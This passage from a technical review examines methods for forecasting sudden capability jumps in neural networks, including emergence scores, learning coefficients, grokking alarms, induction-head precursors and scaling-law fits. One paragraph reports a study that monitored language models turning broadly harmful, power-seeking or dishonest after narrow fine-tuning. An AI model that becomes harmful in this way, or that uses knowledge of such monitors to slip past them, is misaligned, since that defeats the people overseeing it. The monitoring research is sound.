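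If half the neurons had a dimension of 2 and half had a dimension of 3, α₀ would be 2.5 and w would be about 1. If every neuron had a dimension of 2.5, α₀ would be the same but w would be 0.

Xiao and colleagues treat a wider spectrum as a sign of more varied connections and a lower α₀ as a sign of more order. They combine the two into a "degree of emergence" at training step t:

E = (w(t)/w(0)) × log(α₀(0)/α₀(t))

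Suppose, as an invented example, that w grows by half during training while α₀ falls from 3.0 to 2.4. With natural logarithms, E is 1.5 × log(1.25), or about 0.33. E would be 0 if α₀ had stayed at 3.0, regardless of w's growth, and negative if α₀ had risen.

### The score and test results in Pythia models

Xiao and colleagues analysed checkpoints of eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, averaging over ten samples of neurons. In models with more than 100 million parameters, α₀ fell until about step 35,000 and then levelled off. In the 14-million-parameter model it rose slightly, and in the 31-million-parameter model it fell slightly early on and then stopped falling. They did not calculate E for these two models, reasoning that neither had become more orderly. This left out the cases where a low or negative score would have been most informative.

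In the larger models, E rose along with scores on several tests. It was low at every size after 512 steps, and they report that by step 53,000 it grew with the logarithm of model size. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the results included:

| Training step | E | SciQ (science questions) | ARC-Easy (school science) | ARC-Challenge (harder school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.00 | 27% | 29% | 18% |
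| 1,000 | 0.00 | 47% | 32% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.23 | 71% | 42% | 19% |
| 13,000 | 0.53 | 80% | 48% | 21% |
| 53,000 | 0.72 | 84% | 53% | 24% |
| 143,000 | 0.71 | 87% | 58% | 24% |

This is weak evidence that E predicts anything, because each comparison uses E and accuracy from the same checkpoint, and the number of training steps would also correlate with accuracy.

On SciQ, E rose only after the model had started to improve. At step 1,000, accuracy was already 47%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, while E was still zero to two decimal places. E also doesn't indicate which abilities will emerge. It had plateaued by step 53,000, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge never rose above the level of guessing.

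The relationship between E and size is not reliable either. At step 53,000, the 1-billion-parameter model had an E of 0.72 and the 1.4-billion-parameter model had 0.65, although the larger model did better on four of the eight tests and worse on only two.

One experiment suggests that E reflects a network's condition to some extent, and not only how long it has trained. Xiao and colleagues took BERT, an older language model that had already finished training, and trained it further on a mixture of 20% Wikipedia text and 80% random data. Its scores on reading comprehension and logical inference got worse, and E tracked the decline. However, this experiment again compared E with scores measured at the same moments.

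### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

The loss surface offers a measure with a stronger theoretical basis. A network is degenerate at a given setting of its parameters if some slight changes to them leave the loss unchanged. For instance, if one weight doubles and the next one halves, the effects may cancel. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies models with this property, including neural networks.

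The theory measures degeneracy by volume. Take a point where the loss is at a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a secondary property of the surface, often 1, in which case the last factor drops out. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The more slowly the volume shrinks, the lower λ is and the more degenerate the minimum. With two parameters, x and y, and a minimum at zero, the formula gives:

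| Loss near the minimum | Volume left when ε is halved | λ |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 50% | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 59% | 3/4 |
| x² (y has no effect) | 71% | 1/2 |
| x⁴ (y has no effect) | 84% | 1/4 |

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify a setting that halves the remaining gap to the best one. In a model without degeneracy, λ is half the number of parameters, as in the first row. In a degenerate model it can be far lower, so λ also measures how complex the network's solution is.

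Ordinary measures of curvature don't fully distinguish these surfaces. The second and third both have zero curvature in the y direction at the minimum, but changing y eventually raises the loss on only one of them.

The theory also gives a reason to expect jumps. In Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting and updates it with data, the favoured solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

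n × loss + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. The simple one has the lower total up to about 20,000 examples. Beyond that, the complex one takes over abruptly, although neither solution has changed. Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss instead of updating probabilities, and Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis with some support.

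Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint w* and take many small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the parameters back towards w*. They then calculate

λ estimate = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

where β controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. On a degenerate surface, the walk finds plenty of places where the loss is hardly any higher, so the estimate is low.

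The result depends on β and on the strength of the pull, which the researcher must choose. The definition applies only at a minimum, and a network usually isn't at one during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull.

### Stages of training in two transformers

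Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each input was a series of number pairs that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the model had to predict the next value from the earlier pairs. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its input to do a task.

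They plotted the estimated coefficient over training, marked the places where it briefly levelled off, and treated these as boundaries between stages. They then looked for other changes within each stage:

| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use word order |
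| Language | 6,500–8,500 | The first parts of a circuit for copying earlier patterns took shape |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | The rest of the circuit formed, and in-context learning improved |
| Language | After 17,000 | They found no significant change |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | It learned the best guess that ignores the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the earlier pairs |
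| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its last normalisation layer fell to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression | After 320,000 | They found no significant change |

Eight of the ten stages matched a change the researchers could interpret, and training with other seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, measures based on curvature did not show such clear boundaries. The coefficient also requires no test questions or prior knowledge of the circuit, so it could in principle reveal a change nobody had thought to test for.

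However, the method of finding the boundaries does not work for forecasting. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the whole curve and looked for points where its slope was close to zero, which requires measurements on both sides of each point. A forecaster in the middle of a run could not tell a brief plateau from the end of development.

A fall in the coefficient does not always precede a new ability. The coefficient fell in the language model's third stage, just before in-context learning improved, but it also fell in the regression model's third and fourth stages, when the model gained no new ability and became more fragile. Hoogland and colleagues present the two models as case studies and say that a causal link between degeneracy and development remains to be established.

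Barez, Wu and colleagues review research on networks' internal mechanisms in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) and judge the evidence for the coefficient to be "largely retrospective". Researchers detect the transitions after training and match them to known events. The review reports that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance. A version that estimates a separate coefficient for each attention head can show heads taking on different roles, but it takes a lot of compute and has only been tried on toy models. The prospective forecasts that have succeeded, in Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, and in *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), rely on a known circuit instead.

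Wang and Murfet tested a prediction about which solution a network would learn. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two different rules classified perfectly. One rule required the brackets to be properly nested, and the other required only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When two solutions have the same loss, the theory favours the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore calculated how each training example affected each solution's coefficient, changed the mix of examples to raise one of the coefficients, and trained new networks. The share of networks that learned each rule changed.

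This is better evidence than a matching curve, because they chose the change before they saw its effect. The coefficient might also help predict the odds that a run succeeds or fails, a split that Zhao and colleagues observed. But the calculation requires finished examples of both solutions, which a forecaster wouldn't have for an ability that no model has yet, and it doesn't predict when a network will learn either rule.

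### Oscillations early in the loss curve

The training loss itself provides a signal that takes much less compute to measure. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed that the training curves of networks that later grok tend to wobble. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, mainly on addition modulo 97. In one run, it memorised the training problems before step 300 but took about 7,000 steps to generalise.

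They measured how much the training loss wobbled over the first 400 steps by filtering out the smooth downward trend and calculating the energy of what remained, which is essentially its variance. If the loss alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below its trend, the variance is 0.04, compared with 0.0004 if it alternates by only 0.02.

They repeated this over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, using half of the problems for training, and compared the early energy with accuracy on unseen problems at step 10,000. Maps of the two quantities over the grid looked alike, and the settings that produced strong early oscillations were mostly those with which the network later generalised. A researcher could therefore stop an unpromising run after 4% of training.

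The signal predicts whether a network will grok, but not when, and it is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Notsawo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and did not set a threshold, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. High learning rates can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. The runs also differed in settings that the researcher chooses, as in the synergy experiments of Clauw and colleagues, so the settings alone might have predicted the outcomes just as well.

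They attribute the oscillations to the shape of the loss surface. They propose that the network moves slowly along the nearly flat floor of a valley while bouncing between its steep walls, and that the bouncing makes the loss oscillate. They base this partly on plots of the surface along single directions, and they warn that such plots leave out nearly all of its dimensions.

### An alarm based on the order of updates

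Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured the surface more directly, with a quantity called the commutator defect. Take two batches of training examples, A and B. Update the network on A and then on B, return to the starting point, and update on B and then on A. If the slope of the surface were the same everywhere, both routes would end at the same place. Curvature can make the endpoints differ, and the defect measures by how much:

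defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ × ‖η g_B‖)

θ_AB and θ_BA are the two endpoints, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting point. The bars denote the length of a vector.

Xu took the alarm rule from earlier work on modular arithmetic. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training. Xu applied the rule to two new tasks, using models with up to 1.5 million parameters. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and outputs how many are open at each point.

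On SCAN, 12 of the 13 runs grokked. The alarm came first in 11 of them and never went off in the other. On Dyck, it came first in all 15 runs that grokked, although in one it gave only 200 steps' notice. This is a better record than most structural measures have, and Xu fixed the threshold before turning to these tasks. But the alarm says little about how long the wait will be, as runs with the same learning rate and different seeds show:

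| Task and learning rate | Alarm at step | Grokking at step |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| | 200 | 4,400 |
| | 200 | 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| | 1,500 | 16,000 |

In the second group, the earliest alarm came in the run that took longest to grok. Yang's ratio had a similar weakness.

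Xu reports that the lead time follows a power law in the grokking time, with a very close fit on SCAN. This is of limited use for forecasting because the formula requires the grokking time, which a forecaster doesn't know in advance. The two times are also bound to rise together across runs when the lead makes up most of the grokking time. For example, when an alarm comes at step 1,000 and grokking at step 14,500, the lead is 93% of the grokking time.

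The defect can also give false alarms. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, it grew 30- to 50-fold, well beyond the tenfold part of the threshold, even in networks that were trained without weight decay and did not grok. Xu found that the defect's direction distinguished networks that grokked from those that did not better than its size did. Before grokking on the Dyck task, the difference between the two endpoints was two to three times as aligned with the directions in which the network was learning as it would be by chance, which was not the case in networks trained without weight decay.

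Xu also intervened in training. On Dyck, a single push that increased the defect cut the grokking time from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push prevented grokking within the training budget, while gentler noise led to grokking at about 8,500 steps, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in normal runs. On modular arithmetic, increasing the defect had no effect. Suppressing updates outside the directions the network had mainly been moving in slowed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. But this suppression limits the network's movement in general, so it might slow learning even if the defect had no special role.

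Another geometric signal did not work on every task. Xu calculated the share of the weights' movement that lay along a single direction. This share began to fall before the network grokked on arithmetic and Dyck, but on SCAN it kept rising during and after grokking.

Two promising geometric signals failed under further testing by Howe, who used 466 training runs on arithmetic and handwritten digits. Some runs included changes to training that moved the time of generalisation by a factor of up to about 100. In ordinary runs on the digits, the overall size of the weights gave advance notice of generalisation, but the median notice fell to zero in runs where Howe controlled that size directly. A second measure, based on a spectrum and needing no labelled data, at first gave 34,200 steps' notice. When Howe fixed the alarm rule in advance and tried it on new runs, it raised alarms in networks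 that never generalised; the measure had mostly been detecting the changes to training.

Even a measure that reliably predicts grokking might not work for language models. Barez and colleagues point out that grokking experiments differ from ordinary pretraining in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the same examples, and that no study has shown that the numerical results of these experiments apply directly to pretraining.

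## Internal precursors and forecasts of timing

A researcher who knows how a network performs a task can track the circuit for that task instead of the shape of the whole network. If part of the circuit forms before the score on the task rises, it could help predict that ability. Researchers have found circuits that form early for modular addition, copying, grammar and factual recall, and have used a copying circuit to make forecasts.

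### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. This is like counting around a clock face with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network does it by rotation:

1. It turns each number into an angle by multiplying it by w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency.
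2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, which in the main run were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores 1.4.

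Nanda and colleagues used this circuit to define two progress measures, quantities that change gradually as a mechanism forms inside a network. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the five frequencies in the network's output. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems when they remove those frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit instead of memorised answers.

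In the main run, the network memorised the training problems during the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, its loss on unseen problems stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network discarded its memorised solution and generalised only after this period. The circuit had therefore been developing for thousands of passes before the jump.

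To calculate either measure, however, the researchers needed the five frequencies, which they found by reverse-engineering the trained network. They also say they cannot predict from these measures when the jump will happen.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured when the restricted loss fell in 29 transformers that learned addition modulo 97. The loss was halfway down about 1,970 steps before accuracy on unseen problems reached 95%. But accuracy had already reached 16%, compared with 1% for guessing, about a thousand steps before the loss was halfway down. Much of the lead time therefore comes from defining the event as 95% accuracy.

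They also tested how closely the weights follow single waves, a measure that does not require the finished circuit. It rose before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never did.

### Induction heads

An induction head predicts that a sequence will continue as it did earlier in the text. Given the tokens A B C A B, it raises the probability of C. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers make this possible:

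1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position. The position of C then also records that B came before it.
2. At the second B, the induction head looks for a position that records B as the previous token. It finds C and makes C more likely as the next token.

This works even on random tokens, but in ordinary text it can mislead a model. On the first page of *Harry Potter*, models with induction heads were better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

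To detect induction heads, the researchers gave a model a random sequence twice and calculated a prefix-matching score for each head, which is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

In models with more than one layer, both measures rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The benefit from the longer context grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and was similar at every model size. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

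Since the heads and the ability appeared together, the heads gave no notice, and the timing alone could not show that they caused the ability. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In attention, each token has a key, a list of numbers that later tokens use to find it. They let every head mix a token's key, k_j, with the key of the token before it:

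new k_j = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", a head can find a token by what came before it, without a previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, and models with more layers acquired it earlier than they did without smeared keys.

This is good evidence that the ability is normally delayed until the previous-token step forms, so the previous-token head is the natural thing to monitor. The evidence is weaker for large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints of each and did not try removing heads. They acknowledge that these models might instead have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and much else possible.

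### Grammar and factual recall

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how BERT learns grammar. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers compared these links with human annotations. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test in which the model must prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. With all three random seeds, the links appeared abruptly, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise steeply afterwards.

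They then trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for ordinary ones, so this attention structure does contribute to the ability. But rewarding it did not raise the BLiMP score, and it increased the loss from 1.77 to 2.39. Among ordinary models trained with different seeds, those with more of this structure were no more capable. The amount of structure is therefore a poor guide to ability, even if its sudden appearance is a useful sign.

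Chen and colleagues located each onset at the sharpest bend in the curve, which they could identify only once they had measurements from after the bend.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found a similar order in small transformers trained on invented biographies (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025). The models soon learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. Their performance then plateaued before they began to learn facts about individual people. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

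To find out what was happening during the plateau, the researchers saved one model's attention patterns at different checkpoints and trained new models that had to use them. Patterns from later in the plateau helped the new models learn faster, and models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau of their own. The circuit for finding facts had therefore been forming while the score was flat.

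Training a second model to monitor the first takes a lot of compute, but the researchers also found a simpler sign. During the plateau, the model attended more and more to people's names when it was about to state a fact. The researchers did not test whether this increase could predict when the plateau would end.

### Forecasts from the training settings

For induction heads, it is possible to forecast the time before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula with only two settings. B is the batch size, the number of sequences a model processes before each update of its parameters, and C is the context length, the number of tokens in each sequence. The heads begin to form after about

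U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. For three combinations of settings, this gives:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates before the heads form | Tokens before the heads form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 407 million |

With larger batches, the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Model size made no significant difference to the timing across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

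The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both are the number of updates multiplied by the same B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. More convincingly, when the researchers repeated six of the set-ups with three seeds each, the heads formed at similar times.

The training data affect whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token reappeared within a sequence and how reliably the same token followed it again, and found that reliability mattered more. According to their fitted boundary, if 10% of tokens are repeats, the same token must follow again about 37% of the time for the best head to reach a prefix-matching score of 0.5. If only 1% are repeats, the same token must follow about 89% of the time.

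The formula for timing may not carry over to very different data. In the artificial task used in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), longer contexts made induction heads form later, not earlier. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that such results conflict because a longer context provides more tokens and more repetition per update but also makes the earlier occurrence of a token harder to find.

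### Forecasts for individual runs

The formula gives the same forecast for every run with the same settings. Howe tested whether monitoring the previous-token head could distinguish between such runs. The test used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. The models learned an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and passages often recurred at varying distances.

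Howe counted copying as having emerged when a model's advantage on the repeated part of a random sequence reached 2 nats at two consecutive measurements. The alarm went off when a head in the first layer reached a previous-token score of 0.10, a measure of its attention to the token just before. Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, using whichever loss threshold worked best in hindsight:

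| Alarm | Rank correlation with the time copying emerged | Median notice |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Both alarms ranked the runs equally well, but the loss alarm mostly detected the jump as it was happening, and in at least one run it came 25 steps too late. The timing of the models' weak early copying did not predict the time of the jump (correlation −0.03).

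The previous-token alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before the jump, or about 15% of the training up to the jump. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and copying emerged within that interval in all of the other 15. An alarm at step 5,500, for example, gives a forecast that copying will emerge between steps 6,325 and 6,625.

The seeds differed only modestly, with copying emerging between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Without any measurement, a forecast would still need an interval 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 runs, compared with 300 steps for the alarm.

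Howe then froze the rule, recorded it publicly and trained new models. With a wider network and less repetition in the data, copying emerged within the interval in all 10 runs. With a newly generated language, it did so in 9 of 10, which matches the 90% the interval was designed to cover.

### Runs in which the ability cannot form

To check for false alarms, Howe set up runs in which copying could not emerge. Ten models trained on the same language without repetition, which gave them no reason to learn copying, and five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of these 15 runs, or in the six runs where copying was blocked that accompanied the two blind tests.

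Howe had expected false alarms in the runs without repetition, but a previous-token head never formed in those runs. The next token in this language depended only on the current one, so the head had no use without repetition.

Howe therefore designed a language to make the alarm fail. The next token also depended partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even to a model that could not learn to copy. The alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs. The head was necessary for copying, but because it had another use, its presence no longer meant that the model would learn to copy.

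The repaired alarm went off only when the same measurement showed both a sufficiently high previous-token score and some early copying. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs or the ten earlier runs without repetition. In ten ordinary runs in the new language, it ranked the runs correctly by time of emergence and went off a median of 1,900 steps in advance. Early copying had not helped predict timing by itself, but it helped confirm what the previous-token head was for.

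### The alarm time multiplied by 1.19

The fixed delay after the alarm held in two blind tests, but not in further experiments with different training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the delay about 2.3 times as long.

The proportion was steadier across 80 runs in both kinds of language. The alarm typically came 84% of the way to the jump, with a range of 74% to 90%, so the jump came at about 1.19 times the alarm time. Howe noticed this only after the runs had finished, and so fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time and tested it at a new learning rate. All five jumps fell inside the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time, and there were no false alarms in new blocked runs.

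The proportional rule applies to more settings but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, its interval runs from 6,105 to 7,480, a width of 1,375 steps, which is not much narrower than the spread of the original 30 runs. To get a narrow interval for a new training recipe, researchers would first have to run several seeds of it.

Other early signals come at varying fractions of the time to the jump. In Xu's grokking experiments on SCAN, the signal came 47% of the way to the jump at the highest learning rate but only 2.6% at the lowest, so a forecaster would have to multiply the time of the signal by about 2 in one case and 38 in the other. Nobody knows why the fraction was so steady for induction heads. Howe hypothesizes that copying competes with other patterns for the network's updates.

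### Scoring a forecast

Howe's results suggest several rules for testing any early-warning measure:

- **Report notice and correlation together.** The loss alarm had the same correlation as the previous-token alarm but gave almost no notice.
- **Count false alarms on runs where the ability cannot form.** Some of these should contain the precursor for another reason, as in the language designed to defeat the alarm.
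- **Forecast an interval and check its coverage.** A 90% interval should contain about 90% of new events, and its width matters as much as its coverage.
- **Freeze every constant before training the test runs.** This includes the definition of the event, which should be an absolute level of performance. Howe had at first used half of each run's own maximum, and one late outlier was enough to distort it.

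Another alarm for grokking shows why notice and false alarms belong together. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 training problems. They fitted a simple linear model to how these probabilities changed over a short stretch of training, and raised an alarm when the model's error rose far above its usual level for that run. They tested it on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

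| Error needed for an alarm | Grokking runs with an alarm | Other runs with an alarm | Median notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the usual level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two consecutive stretches | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

The lowest threshold gave the most notice, but it raised an alarm in nearly every run. At the middle threshold, which Wang and colleagues had chosen beforehand, only 4 of the 10 alarms were right. With another group of seeds, the same threshold caught none of the runs that grokked. The measure scored 0.93 for separating the two kinds of run, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but that score doesn't show how accurate the alarms were at a given threshold or how much this varied between groups of seeds.

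A measure can score even higher on that scale and still give little warning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored language models that became harmful in general after fine-tuning on narrow data, such as bad medical advice. They measured how far a model's internal activity had moved along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking, and used this to identify harmful checkpoints with a score of 0.989.

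But they had fitted the monitor to estimate behaviour at the same checkpoint. In 20 of 24 runs, it raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where harmful behaviour passed the threshold, but an alarm at that checkpoint gives no advance warning. Such a monitor can replace expensive behavioural tests even if it cannot forecast behaviour.

A forecaster that works well on familiar training runs may also fail when training changes. In Howe's grokking experiments on handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several measures gave a median notice of 10,400 steps. Controlling the size of the weights cut this to zero, because it disrupted the features that had kept false alarms low. The alarm based on weight size alone had failed under the same change.

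### The need for a known precursor

Howe's forecasts are the best evidence so far that an internal measure can predict the timing of a jump in a particular run, but they cover only one ability, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Howe also recorded the frozen rules in a public code repository rather than with an independent registry.

Publicly released language models show the same order of events at larger scale. In five Pythia models, the previous-token head had formed by 1.07 billion training tokens, when copying was still absent, and copying appeared by the next checkpoint. In OLMo 2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens and copying appeared by 21 billion. These checkpoints are too far apart to measure how long before copying the head formed. All five Pythia models also acquired copying at the same checkpoint, so Howe had no differences in timing to predict.

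Most other evidence is retrospective. Barez and colleagues say this of the evidence for the local learning coefficient and of nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede changes in behaviour. In these demonstrations, researchers study the completed mechanism, then trace it through saved checkpoints. The work on grokking, grammar and factual recall followed this pattern. Barez and colleagues conclude that an early-warning signal needs to be tested on future outcomes before anyone can rely on it.

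Developers usually train a frontier model only once, so they would also have no group of seeds for setting an interval and no blocked runs for counting false alarms. Howe suggests making blocked runs by removing the training data that an ability depends on, which would be possible at any scale but expensive at the largest.

The other obstacle is finding the precursor. Researchers knew to monitor the previous-token head because they had already studied the internals of models that could copy. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody has identified an equivalent precursor. A precursor found this way, like the loss threshold of Du and colleagues, helps predict only abilities that earlier models already have.

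## Adding other measures to a scaling-law fit

Even without a known precursor, a structural measure could help more modestly by making a scaling law's predicted scores more accurate. Researchers have already added other information to such fits, including scores on other tests, differences between model families, and measurements from early in training. A structural measure would have to improve on the predictions these already give.

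### Scores on other tests

Compute is a poor basis for comparing model families, because some families get far more ability from the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead compared 77 models from 21 families by their scores on eight standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They reduced each model's scores to three numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that differ most between models.

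These three components accounted for about 97% of the variation. The largest, at nearly 80%, is roughly an average of all the tests. The other two emphasise reasoning and programming.

To predict the error rate on a new task, they put the components S₁, S₂ and S₃ into an S-shaped curve:

error rate = h / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

The βs and α were fitted separately for each task. The constant h, the highest possible error rate, was 1 in most fits. Within a model family, the components changed in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so the formula for a single family becomes an ordinary S-curve in compute. Families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the components.

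Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of the 30 models above that limit. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute, because too many of the fitted models were already near perfect, and they left out GSM8K when computing the components. On all four tasks, the components predicted scores much better than compute or model size did.

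They also published their fitted curves in May 2024. Four months later, they checked the curves against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and found that they still fit.

Part of this success comes from having more data points. A steep but smooth rise across 77 models can look like a sudden jump when only five are plotted. The forecasts also relied on some of the weaker models already scoring slightly above chance. The main test held out larger models rather than new families, so the smallest Llama 2 model was in the fit and the larger ones were in the test.

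Observational scaling laws have another limit for anyone planning a training run. They need the target model's scores on the other tests, so the model must already exist, as Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sloth*. They are better suited to predicting an untested ability of a finished model. For example, Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from the results of weaker models, without knowing how much compute OpenAI had used.

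### Skills and family effects

Maia Polo and colleagues wanted to forecast models that nobody had trained yet. They assumed that a few hidden skills determine a model's scores on 12 tests, and that each skill grows with parameters and training tokens:

skill = family effect + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N × log D)

The βs are the same for every family. The family effect covers whatever N and D leave out, such as the quality of the training data. A forecaster can estimate it from one small model and then predict the larger ones. When tried on 30 families, the method's errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated every test separately. For some tests, the forecasts were still good when all families shared a single effect, but usually the method needs at least one finished model from the family.

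In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 285 models and added prediction intervals. They withheld larger models such as Llama 3 70B from the fit but kept smaller ones from the same families. Nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the true score. The intervals were wide on two hard reasoning tests, GPQA and MuSR, where scores did not rise consistently with size.

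The fitted coefficients are harder to interpret than the forecasts. In Cai and colleagues' fit, a skill based on competition mathematics depended more on training tokens (a coefficient of 0.77) than on parameters (0.43). Maia Polo and colleagues found that a "reasoning" skill, which drew on the same mathematics test, depended mainly on parameters. The two teams share members and used related data, but they defined the skills differently. A coefficient for an internal measure could be just as sensitive to the other terms in the formula.

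Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raised another problem: the main component in an observational scaling law may partly be a stand-in for model size. Kearns built a model in which size influences several distinct capabilities, and these in turn determine the test scores. Each method then had to predict the top fifth of scores on one of 19 reasoning tasks, using models' results on the other 18, except for a baseline that used only the number of parameters. The errors below are squared errors on a transformed scale:

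| Method | Average error, 19 tasks | Average without the hardest task to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Number of parameters | 3.56 | 2.35 |

Both richer methods clearly did better than size, even when the one task that inflated all three averages is excluded. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The size baseline left out training tokens, so some of the gain may come from information that an ordinary scaling law already includes.

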